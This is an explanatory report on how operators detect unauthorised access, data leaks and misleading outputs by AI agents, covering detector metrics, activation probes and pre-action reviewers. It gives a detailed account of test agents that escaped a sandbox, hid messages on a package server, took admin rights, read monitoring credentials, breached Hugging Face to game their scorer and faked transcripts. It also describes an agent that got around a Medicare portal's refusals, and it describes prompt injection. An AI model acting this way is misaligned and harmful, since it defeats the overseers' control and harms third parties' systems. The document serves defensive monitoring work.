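# Automated detection of unauthorised data access, data leaks and harmful or misleading outputs by AI agents

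## What is being flagged, and how a detector is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file reader, a browser or an email client. Each tool call is a structured request to a program, with arguments such as a file name or a recipient. Agents make many calls quickly, often with nobody watching, so the organisations that run them (their operators) use detectors to look for policy violations. A policy violation is an action or output that the operator's rules, the user's instructions or the law does not permit. A detector is any automatic procedure that scores or flags an action, a transmission or an output as a possible violation. It may be a list of text patterns, a small statistical classifier, or a second language model with written instructions.

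Most of what agents do is harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, covers 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and about 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. These figures are estimates, because Anthropic's own model classified each call without seeing the rest of the session, and the company could not tell whether some of the riskiest-looking calls were real or part of a test. They still give a fair idea of a detector's task, which is to find a few bad events among a very large number of ordinary ones.

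### One task, four kinds of violation

Suppose a finance manager asks an assistant to read the September payroll file, add up the hours that temporary staff worked, and email the total to the staffing agency so it can send its invoice. The job takes a few tool calls.

The assistant could read something it isn't allowed to read, such as a file on directors' bonuses that is in the payroll folder but isn't needed for the task. It could also send something it isn't allowed to send, such as the whole payroll file as an attachment instead of one number. In the second case, the assistant had good reason to open the file and to write to the agency, and neither action breaks the rules by itself, but sending the agency the whole file does.

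The assistant could also produce harmful content. If the agency has disputed an earlier bill, the email might threaten its staff. In other deployments, this category includes much more serious material, such as help with building a weapon. The assistant could also say something misleading. It might falsely tell the agency that the manager has approved the invoice, or tell the manager that it checked the total against the timesheets when it never opened them.

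The evidence for each of these is in a different place. A file name in a tool call is enough to reveal access to the bonus file. The false claim about the timesheets looks like any other sentence until someone compares it with the log.

### Permission and authorisation

The assistant may well be able to open the bonus file, because an administrator gave it access to the whole folder. This technical permission determines what a program can do on the computer system. Authorisation is narrower, and requires that someone entitled to delegate this action has done so for this person and this task.

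*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request, authorisation determines whether policy and delegation allow it, and access control enforces that decision. An agent can hold a valid token (a digital pass that a service accepts) and still lack the delegated authority for a particular request.

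Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its wide powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee is not permitted to access the HR database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If the agent runs the query under its own credential, the access check passes and the employee reads the salaries. Sometimes an agent has neither permission nor authorisation, as when agents under test at OpenAI broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The confused deputy is harder to spot because it doesn't bypass any access controls.

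Tighter credentials help limit what an agent can access. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes tokens whose scope matches the task, and designs in which a custodian holds the service credentials, validates the agent's grant and executes the operation itself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that acts on it, because outside services cannot tell an agent from its user when the agent impersonates that user. A token that covers only the September file would stop the assistant from accessing the bonuses, but it would not control which figures from that file end up in the email or what the email claims.

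Permissions are also hard to plan because an administrator sets them in advance, while an agent works out its steps as it goes. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege, meaning the smallest set of permissions that suffices for the job, when nobody can fully predict the actions the job will require. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it from several sources. Detectors exist largely to catch actions that the permissions allow but the task does not call for.

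An agent can depart from its task through its own error or because someone has steered it. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, the assistant might open the agency's last email to find the address, and the email might contain a line asking any AI system that reads it for the complete staff list. The model receives that line as text alongside the manager's request and may comply. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the instruction in something a tool returns. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way around authorisation, a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content uses the user's authority. They propose that the check before each tool call consider together both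 the record of who delegated what to whom and the record of where the text that prompted the call came from.

### What a detector can inspect

The most obvious thing to inspect is content, meaning the words of the email, the attachment or the reply to the manager. Data loss prevention (DLP) software searches it for protected material, and text classifiers search it for harmful material. But content alone is often not enough to decide whether to flag something. The September total is harmless in an email to the agency but possibly confidential in an email to a competitor.

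A detector can instead examine actions and their sequence. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, gives a language model the user's request and the agent's tool calls so far, and asks whether the latest call pursues a goal that the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it without the text that the tools returned, so it never received the injected instruction. They compared it with a simple text classifier that was given everything. The classifier separated hijacked sessions from ordinary ones almost perfectly on the benchmark that supplied its training data, but did no better than chance on a second benchmark, AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which had been trained on neither, separated them well on AgentDojo. Part of the explanation is that five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions and in none of its benign ones, so a classifier trained there can score highly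 by learning the phrases. Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, which may have inflated the monitor's result.

Another option is to track the flow of data. The system labels the payroll file with who may receive it, and applies the same label to anything the agent computes from the file. The attachment then fails the check even if the email describes it as harmless. The September total also fails because it carries the same label, so someone has to decide when a derived figure may be sent.

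The last option is to read the model's internal state with an activation probe. A language model converts text, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads these instead of the text. To build one, a developer runs labelled examples through the model, records the activations, and fits weights that separate the violations from the rest. In the simplest version, the score is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations at one position in the text, w is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to a diagnostic for finding out what information a network holds. It explains that probes now appeal as monitors because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so no second language model has to process the text.

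Probes need access to the model's internals, which customers renting a closed model usually lack. They can also repeat the model's mistakes. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests at several levels of explicitness while keeping the intent fixed. When the wording was softer, the model's internal signal of harm weakened, the model answered more of the requests, and the probes caught fewer of them.

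### When a detector can act

A detector can act after the agent proposes a tool call but before the call runs, when blocking it or asking a person can still prevent the harm. It can also act during the event, by cutting off a reply as the model writes it or closing a connection partway through an upload, or afterwards, by checking the logs. Flagging an edit to a draft late does little harm, since someone can undo the edit, but a late flag on the email to the agency can only start a clean-up.

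Detectors are less accurate when they warn early, because they have less information. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested monitors on groups of interacting agents. Given the context and the policy before the agent acted, GPT-6 Astra was right in 72% of its warnings and Gemini 4 Argon in 74%. Monitors that saw the logged action were right nearly every time. An alarm built for the study reached 98% before the action, so early warnings can be accurate, but general-purpose models did not reach that level unaided.

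### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Most detectors give each event a score and flag any event that scores at or above a threshold the operator chooses. Three rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold.

- Recall is the share of real violations that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of permitted events that it flags wrongly.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real violations.

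Any one of these measures can look good while the detector is useless. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether models acting as monitors could identify agent decisions that a user should be told about. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna, working from the raw record, flagged 90% of the samples that warranted disclosure and 88% of those that did not, so its flags carried almost no information. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* found the opposite failure. The experimenters set thresholds on neutral episodes, then applied them to episodes that put the agents under pressure or gave them an incentive. On those episodes, every warning from GPT-6 Astra was correct, but it caught only 1% of the violations.

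### Rare violations and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all events that are violations. Precision depends heavily on it, but recall and the false positive rate do not.

If an operator's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day and 1 call in 10,000 is a violation, there are 100 violations and 999,900 permitted calls. A detector with 90% recall finds 90 of the violations. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 permitted calls. Of the 10,089 flags that day, 90 are real, so precision is 0.9%. At two minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 336 hours, or a full working day for 42 people.

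| False positive rate | True flags per day | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Better recall would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all 100 violations at the same 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 1.0%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that watches computer systems for intruders. It argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits such a system.

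With π for the base rate, the general formula is:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Both Abbasi and colleagues and *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict violations, use this formula to convert test results into the precision an operator could expect. The conversion matters because test sets contain far more violations than real traffic probably does. In the published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a set where 144 of 165 agent runs were failures. The paper calculates that, at a 10% false positive rate, its combined detector would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

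A detector's precision also depends on the mix of permitted events. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 12% of plainly benign sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.117 if the rest were all plainly benign and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. A precision figure should therefore be reported with both the base rate and the kind of ordinary traffic behind it.

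### Why AUROC can mislead

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, a single number that does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random violation above a random permitted event, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

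The detector in the example has 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is one point on such a curve. Straight lines from that point to the two ends of the curve enclose an area of about 0.945. In the example, 99 of every 100 flags are false, even though most readers would call that area excellent.

AUROC covers every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but an operator with a million calls a day can tolerate only the very lowest. Rates below 0.01% make up one ten-thousandth of the curve's width. If two detectors had identical curves except in that range, where one caught 90% of violations and the other caught none, their AUROCs would differ by less than 0.0001.

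Measured results show the same gap. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor, partly built on activations, with an AUROC of 0.957 on one data set. At the threshold meant to keep false positives within 5%, its recall was 64%. In the million-call example, a 5% rate would mean about 50,000 false flags a day. A linear probe in Karne's study had an AUROC of 0.91 on indirectly worded harmful requests. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 21% of the requests that the model went on to answer, which are the ones that matter to catch. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.004.

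AUROC also does not show when a threshold no longer fits. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed while the underlying model received ordinary updates. The false positive rate changed but AUROC hardly did, so checking AUROC missed most of the damaging updates. Estimating the false positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them. New tools can have a similar effect. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools in their detector's training data, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold.

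### Joining detectors with "or"

An operator who wants to cover all four kinds of violation will run several detectors and act when any one of them flags. Under this "or" rule, recall is at least that of the best single detector, and the false positive rate lies between the largest individual rate and the sum of them all. If two detectors each have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent, together they would catch 99 of the 100 daily violations and raise about 19,900 false flags. Precision would fall from 0.9% with one detector to 0.5% with both. Acting only when both flag would catch 81 violations and raise about 100 false flags, for a precision of 45%.

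Assuming that detectors fail independently can overstate the benefit of combining them. Karne paired seven monitors, each with its threshold set at a 1% false positive rate, and tested them on 344 harmful requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. The best single monitor missed 153 requests and the best pair missed 108, but the pair's false positive rate was 1.8%. When its threshold was loosened to give the same 1.8% rate, the best single monitor missed 116. Most of the improvement therefore came from accepting more false alarms, and in 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. A second detector helps more when it misses different events from the first. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, took 49 harmful prompts that an attack had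 disguised from one classifier. Comparison with a second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, exposed 37 of them.

Errors also add up when a single detector checks every step of a long task, since one flag is enough to stop the work. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested an activation probe on tool calls that leak data, with the threshold set at a nominal 5% of calls. The probe flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes, fewer than the 69% or so expected from independent errors, because the flags clustered in the same episodes. An operator who means to halt whole sessions therefore has to set the threshold per session, because the number of halted sessions cannot be calculated from the per-call rate alone.

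## Unauthorised access: the alerts around the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had detected signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the break-in, and each time the agents carried on or resumed within days.

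OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report in August 2026. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block hacking requests in its products. The agents worked in containers (isolated computing environments) with no direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, an internal server that supplies copies of public packages.

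Agents left messages for one another on that server and exploited flaws in it to reach outside websites. They found leaked Hugging Face credentials online, combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its production machines, and took internal data and source code. They did all of this in trying to pass the test.

### What the sensors measure

Most detection of unauthorised access starts from access logs. When a program or person contacts a service, the service logs the time, the identity used, the source address, the action, the object and the result. Monitoring software gathers these logs from many services and applies rules or statistics to them.

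A port-sweep rule is a simple example. A computer offers its services on numbered ports, and a program can sweep a network for services it can reach by trying the same port on many machines in turn. The monitoring software records each attempted connection, counts how many different machines each source has tried within a minute or so, and raises an alert when the count passes a threshold. Ordinary programs contact the same few machines repeatedly, so the rule distinguishes them from a sweep fairly well.

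Rules for privilege changes don't need to count events, because creating an administrator account or installing a plug-in that can run commands leaves a distinct log entry. Each rule compares that entry with a list of who may make such changes and by what process. These changes are rare in ordinary work, so an operator can review every exception.

A behavioural baseline describes what one identity, such as a user account or a program's assigned role, normally does. The software uses several weeks of logs to count the identity's calls in each hour, by kind, and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these counts. A new hour with x calls gets the score z = (x − μ) / σ. If a role normally makes 10 identity-related calls an hour with a standard deviation of 3, an hour with 40 calls scores 10, far above any sensible threshold. A kind of call that the role has never made before can raise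 an alert without a score.

Such a score measures how unusual an action is, so a new software version can raise it as easily as an intruder can. It can also miss misbehaviour that is already in the history it learned from. OpenAI's agents first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April, so a baseline learned from the server's traffic in May or June would have included some of their activity as normal.

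Service logs also miss whatever happens outside the service. A host sensor, a program on the machine itself, records which processes start, which files they open, what privileges they hold and where they connect. It can flag, for example, a package server that suddenly launches a command shell. The security vendor Elastic matched the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to host-sensor and log rules it already sold, and called the intruder's path familiar. Matching rules to a known attack shows that the behaviour was detectable in principle, but not how often the same rules would fire on a normal working day.

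### Warnings before the intrusion

The earliest warning came from an internal team at OpenAI. Around 26 May, the day agents first reached the internet through the package server, the team saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not mention an automatic sensor behind this observation. It also does not say who assessed the observation or what they decided, but the agents kept their access to the server.

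On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep inside the research environment. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One plausible explanation is that a port sweep looks normal during a test of hacking ability. The responders needed to know whether the agents were attacking their assigned targets or the infrastructure around them, and they could not determine this from the number of machines contacted.

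The sweep was less serious than the agents' access to the package server. They had obtained administrator rights on it at 20:15 UTC the previous evening and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. OpenAI does not mention any alert about these accounts, although privilege rules are meant to catch this kind of event. By 29 June, the agents could run their own commands on the server.

The agents used the package server so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the third warning on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised file repositories and plug-ins that could run commands. The compromise was discovered because the agents had overloaded the server, and with lighter use they might have kept their administrator rights for longer.

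This time OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to the software's developer. It brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' communication, even though responders had identified the board on 27 June. The repair fixed particular flaws but left in place a group of agents that had learned to look for new ones. The agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

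The new board was hard to detect with rules about privileges, because the access controls allowed every request and only the purpose was wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that agents posted messages by creating directories in the server's cache and putting the text in the directory names, which required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

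### Why shared credentials weaken attribution

Until July, OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package server. An access log records which credential made a request, so a suspicious request could have come from any workload that held that credential. An investigator would have to match times and network addresses against other records to find the workload responsible.

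A shared credential also makes one agent's unusual behaviour harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 agents each make about 20 requests an hour, independently of one another, with a standard deviation of 5. If one agent makes 200 extra requests in an hour, that is 200 / 5 = 40 standard deviations above its own baseline. If all 1,000 agents use one identity, the baseline covers their combined traffic, which has a standard deviation of 5 × √1,000, or about 158. The same 200 requests are then about 1.3 standard deviations above the baseline, which is within normal hourly variation.

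A shared credential also makes it harder to respond, because revoking it interrupts everyone who uses it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. After that, agents communicated through a part of the server that required no login, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Anonymous requests are even harder to trace than requests under a shared name. A separate, short-lived credential for each run would tie every log line to one agent, if the server refused requests without one.

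The agents used credentials belonging to real Hugging Face users, including 14 they had found in a public dataset, so the platform's checks could accept their requests as legitimate. Comparing an account's activity with a baseline of its owner's past behaviour can help, since an intruder rarely behaves like the owner, but this requires enough of the owner's history.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

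Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery of the intrusion to a monitoring pipeline that uses AI. The pipeline looks for anomalies in security telemetry (combined logs and sensor readings), and a language model then sorts real signals from daily noise. Correlating several of these signals exposed the compromise.

Correlation means joining alerts that concern the same machine, credential or period, and it can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 machines, 1% show an odd file access on any given day, 1% an unfamiliar use of a credential and 1% a connection to a new destination, so each rule alone flags about ten machines a day. If the three events were independent in normal operation, a machine would show all three on the same day only about once in three years across the fleet. Real coincidences are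 more common because one software update can cause all three. These figures are illustrative, as Hugging Face's disclosure gives no false positive rate for its pipeline.

The disclosure does not give the hour of detection either. Hugging Face wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or later. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted configuration data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command there at 16:07. Hugging Face therefore probably took nearly two days or more to detect the intrusion. By 00:50 on Monday, the agents had downloaded source code. The improvements that Hugging Face announced include an alerting system that pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed the response.

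Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs terminated early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, and that activity declined afterwards. Part of this decline probably came before Hugging Face noticed anything, so the detection may not have ended the attack.

After the intrusion, Hugging Face published a technical timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered the actions from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them with Hugging Face's records from its processing machines and programming interface. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, including 7,677 actions on 11 July. Language models helped the investigators sort through this material in hours instead of days, though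 Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model itself after commercial models refused to process the attack data.

### The alert of 19 July

Testing resumed on 7 July, and OpenAI lists no alert of its own between then and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI read about the intrusion in Hugging Face's disclosure and contacted the company as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

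At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls (calls about credentials and permissions) by roles associated with the package server. OpenAI has not described the rule in detail, but "unusual" implies a comparison with expected behaviour, and a package server has little reason to make many such calls. The alert concerned a new attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nothing connected it with Hugging Face at the time.

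Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Before then, at 14:43, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they had full control of the machine beneath their container, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account, which OpenAI deleted eight hours later. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with monitoring, but a sensor is a weak safeguard if the program it watches can obtain its credentials.

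The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Each company had only part of the evidence, and they had to compare specific credentials and addresses to connect it.

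### Where the time went

The timestamps in OpenAI's report make it possible to calculate the main delays.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through the package server, 26 May | First data extracted from Hugging Face, 11 July | 45 days 10 hours |
| Agents gain administrator rights, 26 June | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | 8 days 23 hours |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | First data extracted from Hugging Face, 11 July | about 14 days |
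| Rebuilt package server goes online, 6 July | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| First data extracted from Hugging Face, 11 July | Next alert at OpenAI, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, 16 July | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | about 4 days |
| Identity alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Some of this time was lost because nobody had detected the activity. The new administrator accounts of 26 June apparently triggered no alert, and neither did the traffic from OpenAI's environment to Hugging Face in July. Better sensors, or a rule applied to existing logs, might have shortened these delays.

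The 14 days after 27 June were different, because the sensor worked and responders found the right source. But staff wrongly judged that the run could continue, and what the responders had learned did not reach the people who handled the next incident. An extra sensor would have given the same staff another alert to assess. The May case seems similar, since people had seen the disallowed access themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* draws a similar distinction in its summary, reporting that the company both missed warnings and failed to act on them.

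The alert on 19 July was good and staff took it seriously, but the loss resulted from the delay of hours between the alert and the shutdown. Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the internal model family responsible for most of the intrusion, but later found another copy still running and shut it down on 29 July.

The June decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks. If most port-sweep alerts came from harmless tests, the on-call staff were applying a rule that usually worked. But being wrong did much more harm than pausing one evaluation would have.

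### What the agents' transcripts add

None of the alerts before the intrusion drew on the agents' chain of thought, the text in which these models reason as they work. A second model can read this text and flag signs of misconduct. OpenAI already did this for some internal uses, mainly coding, but not for most research workloads.

Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining this material. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined anyway. The transcripts therefore contained a fairly direct statement of the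 violation, which a network sensor would miss because it records only the resulting connections.

According to the review, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. An agent stuck on an impossible task therefore deserves closer monitoring, even before it does anything wrong.

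Transcripts are imperfect evidence because an agent may be able to falsify them. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and some found a way to make the transcript show one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found successful substitutions of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may be compatible if they concern different records, but they are hard to compare without a description of each log. Checking transcripts against a record outside the agent's control would reduce the risk of relying on false ones.

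The reviewers did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, and did not verify the company's report. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their figures are good evidence of the scale of the activity, but cannot show when a monitor would have caught it.

OpenAI writes that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also ran auto-review, a tool that checks risky actions before they run, on some of the old sessions and reported that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Both claims are OpenAI's own and concern an attack it already understood, and it gives no false positive rates for either. A monitor that pages staff about this attack might also page them about many harmless runs, and the staff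 would then face the same problem as on 27 June.

### Planned changes to detection and response

OpenAI's plans cover both detection and response. The company intends to collect the same basic data on identities, networks and infrastructure changes across all its research environments. It is adding host sensors to detect workload anomalies and increases in privilege. It also plans to use decoys as tripwires, such as a fake credential that no legitimate program has reason to touch. Automated probes will test whether the controls still work.

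OpenAI aims for its chain-of-thought monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This seems to reverse the burden of proof from June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about which behaviour requires escalation and who may halt an experiment.

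OpenAI says it expects staff to pause work when problems are unresolved, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the pause would be automatic. OpenAI is still building the means to terminate an evaluation when nobody answers the page, and a tool to find and halt every workload of a given type across the company.

If the two 30-minute limits had applied to the alert of 19 July, and everyone had met them, the runs would have paused by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents were reading the stored secrets. This benefit depends on OpenAI meeting the targets, and its report contains no evidence yet that it does. Frequent false alarms would also make the rule disruptive, because each one that staff could not resolve in time would stop legitimate research.

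### The Medicare portal: a breach without an alert

While investigating its models' earlier behaviour, OpenAI found a breach that had set off no known alarm. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending used a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusals. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file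 names.

The breach took place on 18 June UTC, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Counting from 19 June, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it to Services Australia, 83 days in total. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI contacted the victim on the day it found the credentials.

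The portal's owner also failed to detect the breach. Log rules commonly flag a series of refused requests followed by a successful one from the same source, and a host sensor could have reported the new file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The portal was an old, standalone system that held only aggregated data, which may explain why it received less attention, but none of the published accounts establishes which logs it kept or whether anyone reviewed them.

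OpenAI's email did not produce a quick response either. The company sent it at 2:42 am Australian time to an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre, but it checked this inbox once a day. Staff first saw the message 35 and a half hours after it arrived, began to test the claim after the weekend, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

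## Reviewing an action before it runs: Codex auto-review and Claude Code auto mode

The alerts around the Hugging Face intrusion all concerned actions that agents had already taken. A detector that runs before a tool call can stop the action. In one such design, a second language model reads the proposed call and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. OpenAI and Anthropic use this design in their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code.

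Without such a reviewer, the developer can approve risky actions one at a time or switch the prompts off, which removes the protection. People who face too many prompts start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue.

### Which actions reach the reviewer

Reviewing every action would be slow, so both products let most through without review. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where by default it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. Its reviewer, auto-review, acts only when the agent asks to do something outside these limits. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, auto-review changes who answers these requests but gives the agent no new permissions.

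*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Without the reviewer, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of three.

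Claude Code's auto mode reviews only some types of action before they run, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run without review, as do actions on the user's own list of exceptions. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the developer can check them later through version control. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Auto mode suspends any exception broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, such as one for all Python commands.

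### One decision: uploading a log file

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails on the company's build server. The agent finds a long log file and is about to post it on a public code-sharing site to link to it in a bug report. The log might contain an access token or the names of internal machines.

In Codex, the agent must request approval because the upload needs network access. The reviewer receives the exact command and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the developer's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. The reviewer does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill gaps, but rarely does.

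The reviewer then weighs risk against authorisation. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has sufficiently authorised. OpenAI's documentation lists sending private data to untrusted destinations among the actions to block. The developer asked only for a diagnosis, so the reviewer should deny the upload. If the developer had asked the agent to post the full log on that site, approval would be more likely, though a token in the log would still be a reason to refuse.

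Claude Code's classifier receives less information, only the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they can contain injected instructions. The classifier therefore never reads the log, and has to judge the upload by its destination and the developer's request. Anthropic's default rules block a very similar case, in which an agent tried to share a script for debugging through a public site.

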